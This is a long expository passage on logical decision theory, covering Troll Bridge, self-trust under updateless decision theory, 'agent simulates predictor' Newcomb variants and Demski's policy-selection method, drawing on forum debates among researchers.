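### An agent that could take the risk

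An agent that uses probabilities ought to do better, since it could judge an explosion unlikely and cross. Demski's probabilistic agent gives probability 0 to anything PA refutes. It follows a chicken rule, under which it crosses if crossing has probability 0 and stays off if staying off has probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, staying off in a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

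Let B again be "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves B and that the agent crosses.
2. Because the agent respects proofs, its expected payoff for crossing is −10 if crossing has a probability above 0. It would then prefer to stay off and get 0.
3. But it crosses, so crossing must have had probability 0, and the agent must have followed the chicken rule.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
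5. So □B → B, and by Löb's theorem PA proves B.

If PA were inconsistent, it would refute every sentence, so crossing would have probability 0 and step 3 would still hold. The agent is now certain that crossing yields −10, so it stays off the bridge.

The argument requires only that an explosion be worse than staying off, so it works equally well if an explosion loses the agent only 0.000001. With that loss and a gain of 10, crossing has the higher expected payoff as long as the probability of an explosion is below about 99.99999 per cent. The agent may think the chicken rule is very unlikely to apply and still refuse to cross, because its probability of an explosion, given that it crosses, is 1.

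Changing how the agent breaks ties does not help, since the troll can also punish crossing after a tie. Nor does making the agent cross at random now and then so that it can learn from experience that the bridge is safe. Random exploration serves much the same purpose as the chicken rule, because both keep every action possible so that the agent can form sensible expectations about it. Demski's troll therefore treats exploration as another bad reason for crossing, and the Löbian argument works as before.

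Demski also considers an agent that uses logical induction, explores at random and faces a long series of such bridges. It may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then find the Löbian proof and stop crossing. Demski states this result without proving it.

An agent that learns from rewards without reasoning about proofs can also fail if the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent explores. But it crosses if it starts with a high enough expectation of success, whereas the agents that reason about proofs reach the same pessimistic conclusion whatever they believed at the start.

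### Is the reasoning mistaken?

A commenter restated the proof so that it sounds reasonable: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means I have proved that I am consistent, so I am inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Demski accepted the paraphrase but was not persuaded that the reasoning is sound, and compared it to a chess player's mistake. The player sees that moving the queen into danger leads to checkmate in four moves, but rejects the move because only poor players put their queen in danger, and a poor player would bungle the checkmate. This is the wrong order, because the player should work out where the move leads before deciding that only a poor player would make it.

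The commenter answered that a weak player with evidence but no proof of the checkmate may be right to distrust the move. Demski conceded this, and agreed that a move that already looks foolish can be evidence of further mistakes. He objected to the circular case, where the player calls the move foolish only because mistakes would follow, and expects those mistakes only because the move is foolish. Demski could imagine treating the proof-based agent like the sensible player, since it never takes a risk without a proof. But the probabilistic agent could cross as a calculated risk, and has no prior reason to think that crossing is foolish.

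This seems right, because the restatement defends an agent that needs a proof before it acts, and the probabilistic agent doesn't need one. Another commenter argued that someone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but that the agent should not use that inference to decide whether to step onto it. Demski agreed. Some defenders of proof-based decision theory instead accept that the agent's action can control whether PA is consistent. For Demski, this is the crux, and anyone who accepts it has little reason to think that Troll Bridge counts against the theory.

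Other commenters suggested that an agent's limits might let it escape the argument. An agent that is confident of its consistency, but has not found the Löbian proof, would cross because the expected payoff is positive. Demski replied that even an uncertain agent accepts proofs, so it would become certain as soon as it found this one. One of the commenters then objected that the argument has a problem under either reading of □. If □ means "provable in PA", a limited agent might cross because it has not seen the proof of B, so step 2 fails. If □ means "found by the agent's own search", Löb's theorem in its usual form does not apply, because such a search finds only finitely many theorems. Demski pointed to a bounded version of Löb's theorem, proved by Andrew Critch, but acknowledged that it needs further assumptions and that a limited search may not find the right proof. The argument can therefore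 still apply to limited agents, but not to all of them.

An agent might also stop thinking before it finds the proof, or erase the proof from memory and start again. The commenter who proposed this said it might also help in "agent simulates predictor", where an agent likewise loses by working out too much. Demski objected that the proof is short, so the agent may find it before deciding to stop, and that an agent that always stops early has to act on poor beliefs, because good ones take time to form. Erasing the proof can also leave an agent worse off. Suppose a predictor rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent has realized that the predictor does this. An agent that realizes this and then forgets it can still be punished, but no longer knows how to avoid it.

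Demski's preferred solution is for the agent to learn from experience what each action leads to, and to keep those expectations even when they conflict with a provable conditional. An agent that has safely crossed many similar bridges would expect to get 10 for crossing. A commenter worried that such an agent ignores conclusive evidence. Demski accepted this as necessary for crossing, since an agent whose expectations always follow what it can prove will be misled by the Löbian argument. Dropping the chicken rule would be worse, because the spurious proofs it prevents are far more common than troll bridges.

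### Trust as having no wish to modify

Demski and colleagues revisit the problem of successors for agents that maximize expected utility. They define trust without reference to proof. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other agent, given the opportunity, so trust depends on which modifications are available. In their theorems, the two agents are the same agent on two occasions, and trust means that the agent never strictly prefers an action that changes its response on another occasion.

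The agents follow updateless decision theory. A policy specifies an action for each possible observation, and in UDT 1.1, Wei Dai's later version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. A single assumption, Policy Fairness, is enough to ensure that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Under Policy Fairness, the expected utility of a policy depends only on outward behaviour, so any policy that involves self-modification is worth exactly as much as one that produces the same behaviour without it.

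The proof is short because it has to establish hardly any trust. The agent makes all its decisions in one large computation, so it never has to rely on a decision it has not yet made. This approach does not meet the Vingean principle, because every later choice is predictable.

Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, learns that it is in the second round, and presses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability p, its expected payoff is 5p for red and 10(1 − p) for green. It therefore presses red if p is above two thirds, even though pressing green twice is the best policy. Such an agent would have reason to modify itself to follow UDT 1.1.

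To rule this out, the second theorem adds an assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions, considered separately, also looks at least as good. UDT 1.0 then never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, since the agent trusts itself only because they have assumed that its separate choices are coordinated. Their third theorem replaces both earlier assumptions with five that are more detailed.

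| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each self-modifying action changes the response to one other observation, and the new response does not modify the agent further |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Modifying a response is worth the same as only pretending to do so when the policy already contains the new response |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | For any two observations, the agent expects at least as much from knowing that its second action belongs to the best pair as from knowing which action that is |
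| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the action it would choose by itself at the second observation also belongs to the best pair |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, but need not know which actions it will take |

Fine-Grained Fairness implies that modifying the agent's response to another observation is worth no more than the best pair of an ordinary action now and a response later. Faith in Joint Argmax implies that the agent expects at least that much if it knows only that its later response will belong to the best pair. Under the last two assumptions, the agent knows that its response will belong to that pair anyway. Some ordinary action is therefore worth at least as much as the modification. This time, the agent trusts a later choice that it cannot predict because it knows how it will make that choice.

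Demski and colleagues criticize their own assumptions. Faith in Joint Argmax is like knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what it is, which comes close to breaking the Vingean principle. The agent must also hold expectations about its own expectations, so it needs a theory of probability that can handle statements about itself. The agent now needs justified confidence in the quality of its future reasoning, although Löb's theorem is no longer the obstacle.

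Demski and colleagues start from logical induction in seeking a more realistic theorem, but it does not combine easily with updateless decision theory (UDT). An updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost arbitrary. The agent's observations should also include everything it has learned by thinking, but a sentence listing all its current probabilities is far longer than any sentence to which it currently assigns one. Eisenstat has proposed extra coherence rules for these long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that such rules, with some further conditions, would yield a theorem for UDT 1.0, but they have not proved one.

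A predictor that works by proof can also violate the fairness assumptions. It may be able to prove that a program takes one box after rewriting itself, but not that another program takes one box without rewriting itself. The two programs then behave alike but receive different payoffs, so the agent may have good reason to modify itself.

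## Whether two-boxing is right when consistency is unknown

In the version of LaVictoire's game where the agent uses PA and the predictor uses ZFC, the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. A comment under LaVictoire's 2015 post suggests one could argue that the agent is right to do so, because the agent's theory does not prove that the predictor's theory is consistent, either in this game or in Slepnev's model. But the commenter was worried that PA proves "if A()=1, then U()=0" and does not prove the same conditional with U()=1,000,000. The commenter would have found it easier to accept PA proving both or neither.

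### The case for each choice

The defence of two-boxing can start from the fact that, whatever theory the predictor uses, the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. The argument for one-boxing also needs the premise that the opaque box's contents match the agent's choice, and an agent that reasons in PA cannot prove this about a predictor that uses ZFC. If it took one box, it would give up a certain $1,000 because of a link it cannot prove exists. In LaVictoire's game the agent has also established that the opaque box is empty, so one-boxing would leave it with nothing.

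Philosophers who favour two-boxing tend to judge a decision theory by the advice it gives to someone already in the situation. In their view, if one-boxers end up richer, that is because the predictor gave better options to agents who were going to choose irrationally. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* criticises functional decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, partly for advising agents to take one box even when both boxes are transparent. An agent that has computed the prediction is in nearly the same position, since it knows what is in the opaque box without looking.

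However, the commenter's worry is a good reason to doubt that the agent takes both boxes out of ignorance. If it were just unsure about the predictor, its theory would not settle the payoff of one-boxing, but PA proves that the payoff is $0. PA verifies ZFC's proof that the agent takes both boxes, so in PA, "the agent takes one box" implies that ZFC has proved something false. The agent therefore evaluates one-boxing only as a case in which the predictor is wrong.

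But the predictor is right, because it reasoned about this agent's program. If we replace the agent with a program that simply takes one box, ZFC has a short proof that it does so, the predictor fills the box, and the program gets $1,000,000. The agent's proof of $0 is correct about the box as it stands, but doesn't account for why the box is empty.

### Ordinary doubt is not enough

Suppose the agent has not worked out the prediction and is unsure whether the predictor's theory T is consistent. Let p be the agent's probability that T is consistent, and assume p is the same whichever action the agent considers. If T is consistent, the prediction is correct. If T is inconsistent, the predictor fills the box with some probability r that does not depend on the agent's choice.

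| If T is inconsistent, the predictor | Expected payoff of one box | Expected payoff of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| always fills the box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 − $1,000,000p |
| always leaves it empty | $1,000,000p | $1,000 |
| fills it with probability r | $1,000,000(p + (1 − p)r) | $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − p)r |

In every row, the expected payoff from one-boxing exceeds that from two-boxing by $1,000,000p − $1,000. The threshold of 0.001 from the last section therefore does not depend on what an inconsistent predictor would do. An agent that thinks T has only a 1 per cent chance of being consistent still expects $9,000 more from taking one box.

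Even this overstates the case for two-boxing, because an inconsistent theory can still lead to a correct prediction. LaVictoire's predictor stops at its first proof of A()=1 or A()=2. An inconsistent T proves both, so the contents of the box depend on which proof comes first. If the proof of the agent's actual action is short and every derivation of a contradiction is long, the predictor finds the correct proof first and stops. If it reads only proofs of up to N symbols, it may never reach a proof of the wrong action.

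The choice therefore depends on the probability that the predictor finds the true proof before a false one. Suppose the agent is certain that T is inconsistent, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the predictor finds the true proof first, whichever action the agent takes. The calculation is the same with 0.01 in place of p, and one-boxing again has the higher expected payoff, by $9,000. The result is different for a predictor that searches only for a proof of A()=1, with no limit on proof length, because if T is inconsistent, that predictor always finds a proof and fills the box.

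So uncertainty about consistency does not justify two-boxing unless the agent is almost sure that its choice is unrelated to the predictor's answer. Such uncertainty also does not explain the two-boxing in LaVictoire's game, since the agent in *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* can prove that ZFC is consistent and still takes both boxes.

### When two-boxing counts as evidence

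The assumption that p is the same for both actions can fail. This difficulty came up in an online discussion of a probabilistic agent designed for problems of this type. The agent compares the expected payoff of each action, conditional on taking it. In the case discussed, the predictor has stronger axioms and more computing power than the agent, so the agent cannot compute the prediction first.

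A commenter asked whether the agent was sure to take one box, even if it thought the predictor's axioms were probably consistent. The designer had no proof of this, and described how the agent might argue itself into two-boxing:

1. If the agent takes both boxes, then either it has done something stupid or the predictor's theory is inconsistent.
2. The agent almost never does anything stupid, so inconsistency is much the likelier explanation.
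3. An inconsistent predictor fills the box whatever the agent does, so two-boxing very probably pays $1,001,000.
4. One-boxing cannot pay more than $1,000,000, so the agent should take both boxes.

Let s be the probability that the box is full, given that the agent takes both. Two-boxing then has an expected payoff of $1,000 + $1,000,000s, which is more than $1,000,000 only if s is above 0.999. An agent with enough confidence in itself can meet this condition even while thinking T is almost certainly consistent.

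Suppose the agent starts with a 1 per cent probability that T is inconsistent. It expects to take both boxes whenever T is inconsistent, and to take both by mistake once in every 100,000 cases when T is consistent. Out of 100 million cases, T is inconsistent in 1 million, and the agent takes both boxes in all of them. T is consistent in the other 99 million, and the agent takes both boxes in 990 of them. So if the agent takes both boxes, the probability that T is inconsistent is 1,000,000 out of 1,000,990, or about 0.99901, just above the threshold.

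| Chance that the agent mistakenly takes both boxes when T is consistent | Probability that T is inconsistent, given two-boxing | Expected payoff of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.50251 | $503,513 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.90992 | $910,918 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.99020 | $991,197 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.99901 | $1,000,011 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.99990 | $1,000,901 |

The more the agent trusts itself not to make mistakes, the better two-boxing looks, and greater confidence that T is consistent does not remove this problem. If the agent assigns inconsistency a probability of only one in a million, it still prefers both boxes once it expects to make a mistake in fewer than about one in a billion cases.

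The argument has two faults. The first is that it assumes the agent takes both boxes when T is inconsistent and almost never otherwise. This agent is weaker than the predictor and may be unable to tell whether T is consistent. If it can't tell, it is equally likely to take both boxes either way, so its choice is no evidence about T.

The second fault appears when the agent acts on the argument. It takes both boxes whether or not T is consistent, so a "mistake" that was supposed to occur once in 100,000 cases happens every time. The probability of inconsistency given two-boxing falls back to 1 per cent, and the expected payoff is $11,000. The circular reasoning resembles that in Troll Bridge, where an agent stays off a safe bridge because it treats crossing as a sign that its own theory is inconsistent.

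The designer concluded that an agent that reasons like this is wrong to trust itself so much, although we would want an agent that can trust itself and be right. Making the agent doubt itself would restore one-boxing here, but it would create a serious problem elsewhere, because an agent that has to make a series of decisions needs to rely on its own later choices. The designer wanted to replace conditional expectations with something closer to "what would happen if the agent took both boxes", but had no coherent way to define it.

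The designer first read the commenter's worry the other way round, taking one-boxing as the evidence of inconsistency. That reading can also favour two-boxing, if an inconsistent predictor leaves the box empty. Two-boxing then pays $1,000 for certain, and one-boxing is worse only if the probability of inconsistency, given one-boxing, is above 0.999. LaVictoire's agent is an extreme case, because PA proves that if the agent one-boxes, the prediction was wrong and the box is empty.

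### Is the problem fair?

A two-boxer might accept all this and say the problem is unfair. Nobody thinks a decision theory is worse because it loses money when a predictor rewards only agents that choose the first option in alphabetical order. Yudkowsky and Soares defend Newcomb's problem against the charge of unfairness by pointing out that the predictor responds only to what the agent does, not to how it decides. That defence does not cover "agent simulates predictor", because two programs that both take one box can get different payoffs if the predictor can follow the reasoning of only one of them.

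Slepnev has defined three classes of fair problems for updateless decision theory: games with a single player, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. The three are essentially equivalent, and "agent simulates predictor" does not translate into any of them. It does not seem fair in spirit to Slepnev either. But Slepnev has not found a satisfactory class of fair problems for ordinary programs without oracles, so the judgment that "agent simulates predictor" is unfair rests partly on the lack of a definition for such programs.

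Wei Dai uses a different test, under which a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one. "Agent simulates predictor" captures something about bargaining, where a player known to be a good predictor can lose to one who simply makes a high demand. Dai sees no reason to set the problem aside unless solving it requires doing worse on other problems, and argues that it does not. If one decision theory does well on problems like this and another does well on the rest, we can combine them into a third, which works out what kind of problem it faces and then applies the right theory.

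Dai's argument leaves out the time the agent needs to recognize the problem. The combined theory is also a program, and a weak predictor has to predict it. If recognizing the problem takes a long computation, the predictor cannot follow it and may leave the box empty before the agent has chosen the right theory. The argument works if the agent can recognize the problem quickly, which is plausible when someone gives the agent the source code of a short program, but much less plausible in a real negotiation.

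Jessica Taylor makes the problem fair by repeating it. The agent and predictor play a long sequence of games, and computing power grows enough from one game to the next that both can simulate all the earlier ones. The predictor is a logical inductor that learns from the agent's past actions. If the agent always takes one box, the predictor eventually learns this regardless of the agent's source code, so only the agent's behaviour matters.

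*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* develops a theory for sequences of this type. An agent following it takes one box in "agent simulates predictor" and does not need to explore at random. The agent considers many hypotheses about how its payoff depends on its choice, and favors optimistic ones when deciding how to act. This can be disastrous. Suppose a button gives an electric shock every time, but for each n the agent has a hypothesis that the button gives n shocks and then a reward forever after. The agent keeps pressing, because after every shock there is still a hypothesis under which the next press gives a reward.

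### Could a stronger agent always defy the predictor?

Finnveden (2019) writes in *Formalising decision theory is hard* that nobody has a formal theory that gives the right answers even to all the standard toy problems. In the comments, Vanessa Kosoy and Abram Demski argued at length about whether "agent simulates predictor" should count as one of those problems.

Kosoy thinks decision theorists are wrong to take the agent's model of the world as given. An agent has to learn that it faces a reliable predictor, normally by meeting the predictor many times. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, an agent that learns from rewards comes to take one box because one-boxing earns more money. This happens even with a weak predictor that learns from the agent's past choices. If the predictor studies only the source code and ignores what the agent does, Kosoy's agent settles on two-boxing, and Kosoy does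 not consider this a failure.

Kosoy once suggested, half jokingly, that we could write a "predictor" for the Prisoner's Dilemma whose only instruction is to defect, with a note in the code reading "I am defecting only because I know you will defect." This program's prediction is correct against any opponent that defects, but no opponent can influence what it does, so nobody should cooperate with it in the hope of being rewarded. Demski agreed that some predictors are so weak that the agent should ignore them. They disagree about how weak a predictor must be for that to apply.

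They first tested it on an impatient agent. Suppose the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice, and a dollar at the next meeting is worth d dollars to the agent now. If the box is full, taking both boxes gains $1,000 now but loses $1,000,000 next time, so it is worthwhile only if d is below 0.001. Kosoy said that such an agent should take both boxes because it prefers a small gain now to a large one later. Demski replied that the agent would also prefer to have been a predictable one-boxer, and that the problem can arise without impatience. In the last game of a series, even a patient agent has nothing to gain later by one-boxing. If everyone can foresee which game is last, the incentive to one-box may also disappear from many earlier games, working backwards from the last.

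Demski therefore asked Kosoy to imagine that both programs have each other's source code and time to compute before the first game. The predictor could then predict correctly from the first game, by learning from similar cases it has worked through. Kosoy objected that a predictor much weaker than the agent cannot be reliable in this way, because the agent could compute the prediction and do the opposite. Demski answered that the agent could do this but has no particular reason to, so the predictor has no reason to expect it.

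The payoffs support Demski here. An agent that always defies the predictor takes both boxes when the opaque box is full, as a two-boxer would anyway. When the opaque box is empty, it takes only that box and gets nothing instead of $1,000, just to prove the predictor wrong. LaVictoire's agent could defy the predictor in this way, but it takes both boxes whatever the prediction is, so a predictor with far less computing power predicts it correctly.

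Kosoy's objection does establish that the agent's restraint has to be visible to the predictor. Demski suggested that an agent might learn this restraint while it deliberates. It would spend the first part of its time on smaller games sampled at random, trying only to score well in each. It could learn from these games that it scores better by deciding early, while the predictor can still follow its reasoning, and then do so in the real game. If it learned this too late, Demski thought two-boxing was probably the best it could still do.

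Kosoy found this fairly reasonable and proposed a way to formalize it, using a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in place of Newcomb's problem. In each round, the predictor sees the agent's internal state and tries to simulate the agent. The simulation succeeds if the agent runs no program that is too computationally demanding for the predictor, which then plays whatever it predicts the agent will play. If the simulation fails, the predictor might, for example, defect. The agent learns hypotheses that describe only part of the world, and judges each by the payoff it guarantees. One hypothesis is that the predictor cooperates if the agent runs no such demanding programs and cooperates. This guarantees the payoff of mutual cooperation. If the predictor cannot be exploited, no strategy does better, so the agent comes to cooperate.

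Kosoy's agent can also learn exactly how the predictor's output depends on the agent's own state and still cooperate. This is because a hypothesis describing that dependence does not predict what state the agent will be in, so it guarantees only the payoff of mutual defection. However, the agent has to be able to learn that its own thinking has consequences, which makes learning harder. It also needs repeated rounds, so Kosoy's model does not establish what an agent should do in a single game.

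Nesov was inclined to agree with Kosoy that the purely logical problem is unfair, but he suggested that a predictor the agent can manipulate may do best to give up, as it does when it leaves the box empty. The predictor then acts as if it had committed in advance, though its only commitment is to being the simple program it is. On this view, each player tries to commit before the other, and an agent that computes the prediction before deciding lets the predictor commit first.

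### Deciding before deducing too much

Nesov had suggested a way to win that race soon after Slepnev published the "agent simulates predictor" model. The agent could decide quickly, without simulating the predictor and using only a small part of its resources, so that the predictor has a chance to work out what the agent will do. Slepnev thought this might one day solve the problem, but did not know how to formalize it in general.

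A crude version is modeled on FairBot. The agent takes only the opaque box if it finds a short proof that the box is full, and otherwise takes both. If the predictor uses the same theory, and both search limits are high enough for a bounded form of Löb's theorem, each finds the proof it needs and the agent gets the million. But this agent does not compare payoffs. If someone filled the opaque box for every visitor, the agent would prove that the box was full, take it alone, and needlessly give up $1,000.

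Demski, posting as abramdemski, proposed a more general method in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). It uses a logical inductor, the reasoner from the last section that prices mathematical sentences like shares. In game number n, the agent first runs the inductor for only f(n) days, where f(n) is much smaller than n, such as the logarithm of n. It uses these early beliefs to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the beliefs of day n as input and returns an action. The agent then runs the inductor to day n and takes the action the policy returns.

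```
m = f(n)
for each policy p:
    value(p) = expected payoff U(x) on day m,
               given that f(x) = m and the policy in game x is p
choose the policy with the highest value
(now and then, choose a policy at random instead)
```

The early inductor evaluates an unspecified game x because n may be too large for it to have sensible beliefs about. The random choices ensure that it gets some evidence about every policy. The agent also has to add new policies to its list slowly, or its estimates for most of them would be poor.

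In Demski's version of "agent simulates predictor", the predictor runs the same kind of inductor as the agent for g(n) days, fewer than n. For example, suppose f(n) is log₂ n and g(n) is √n. If n is 1,048,576, then f(n) is 20 and g(n) is 1,024. On day 20 the agent does not know what the predictor will do, so it can still treat the contents of the box as depending on its policy, and it chooses a policy of taking one box. The predictor has time to recompute those 20 days, so it finds the policy and fills the box. By day 1,048,576 the agent can tell that the box is full, but its policy already determines how it acts on that knowledge.

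The agent can also adjust its policy to the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95 per cent, the best policy is to take one box just over 95 per cent of the time. This pays almost $1,000,050 on average, since the agent takes both boxes and collects the extra $1,000 in nearly one game out of 20. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its probability of one-boxing, the best policy is to take one box every time.

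A logical inductor that runs for long enough learns to trust a stronger theory whose results keep turning out right, so the relative strength of the two programs depends only on how many days each one runs. Whether the predictor's theory is consistent therefore no longer needs separate treatment.

### What an early decision costs

Demski calls the method a "dirty trick", mainly because nothing in it determines f. In the example above, a predictor that could run for only 10 days would not reach the policy the agent chooses on day 20. The agent could choose on day 5 instead, but its beliefs would then be close to arbitrary, and a foolish policy chosen that early would still bind it on day 1,048,576. The theorems guarantee only that the policies eventually become good, which takes longer when f grows more slowly.

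Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for such problems at the start and settle its response as soon as it found one. Demski answered that the inductor's initial beliefs are not good enough for the agent to recognize them. This is also a difficulty for Dai's combined theory, because the agent must identify the problem before it can choose how to reason about it.

Richard Ngo suggested adding a stage, in which even earlier beliefs would decide how to use the early ones. Martín Soto, who had worked on similar schemes, replied that extra stages can help in some cases but that the trade-off remains. An agent that chooses too early knows too little to choose sensibly, but if it waits too long, it will have learned facts it needed not to act on. To find the right moment in general, it would already have to know which facts belong in which group. Soto concluded that no general solution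 exists, and that a good choice of f must depend on the problems an agent is likely to meet.

An agent may know some facts from the start. Demski imagines a creator who wants flowers planted and runs an agent only if its code shows that it will plant them. The agent would rather not plant, but it prefers planting to never existing. If it can choose its policy before it knows whether it exists, it chooses to plant. But if its axioms imply that it exists, no choice of f is early enough, and it has no reason to plant. For the same reason, an agent that began with "the opaque box is empty" among its axioms would take both boxes.

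The chosen policy is also fixed. It may be able to detect that another policy does better and imitate it, but nothing ensures this, so thinking longer does not reliably improve the agent's policy. The method also does not help with Troll Bridge. Demski expects the agent to stop crossing at some point for any f that keeps growing, because the early inductor eventually finds the Löbian proof.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* argues that we can substitute different programs for an agent from outside and see how the payoff changes. The agent itself is one particular program, and the box has one particular content, so from inside it is much less clear what "if the agent took one box" should mean. The agent can recover something like the outside view by going back to an earlier stage of its reasoning, but each stage gives a different answer about what depends on its choice. On day 20, taking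 one box is worth $1,000,000, but once the agent can compute the prediction, taking both is worth $1,000 more. Demski does not think that either stage has a special claim to be correct, although some stages come closer than others to what we ordinarily mean by the consequences of a choice.
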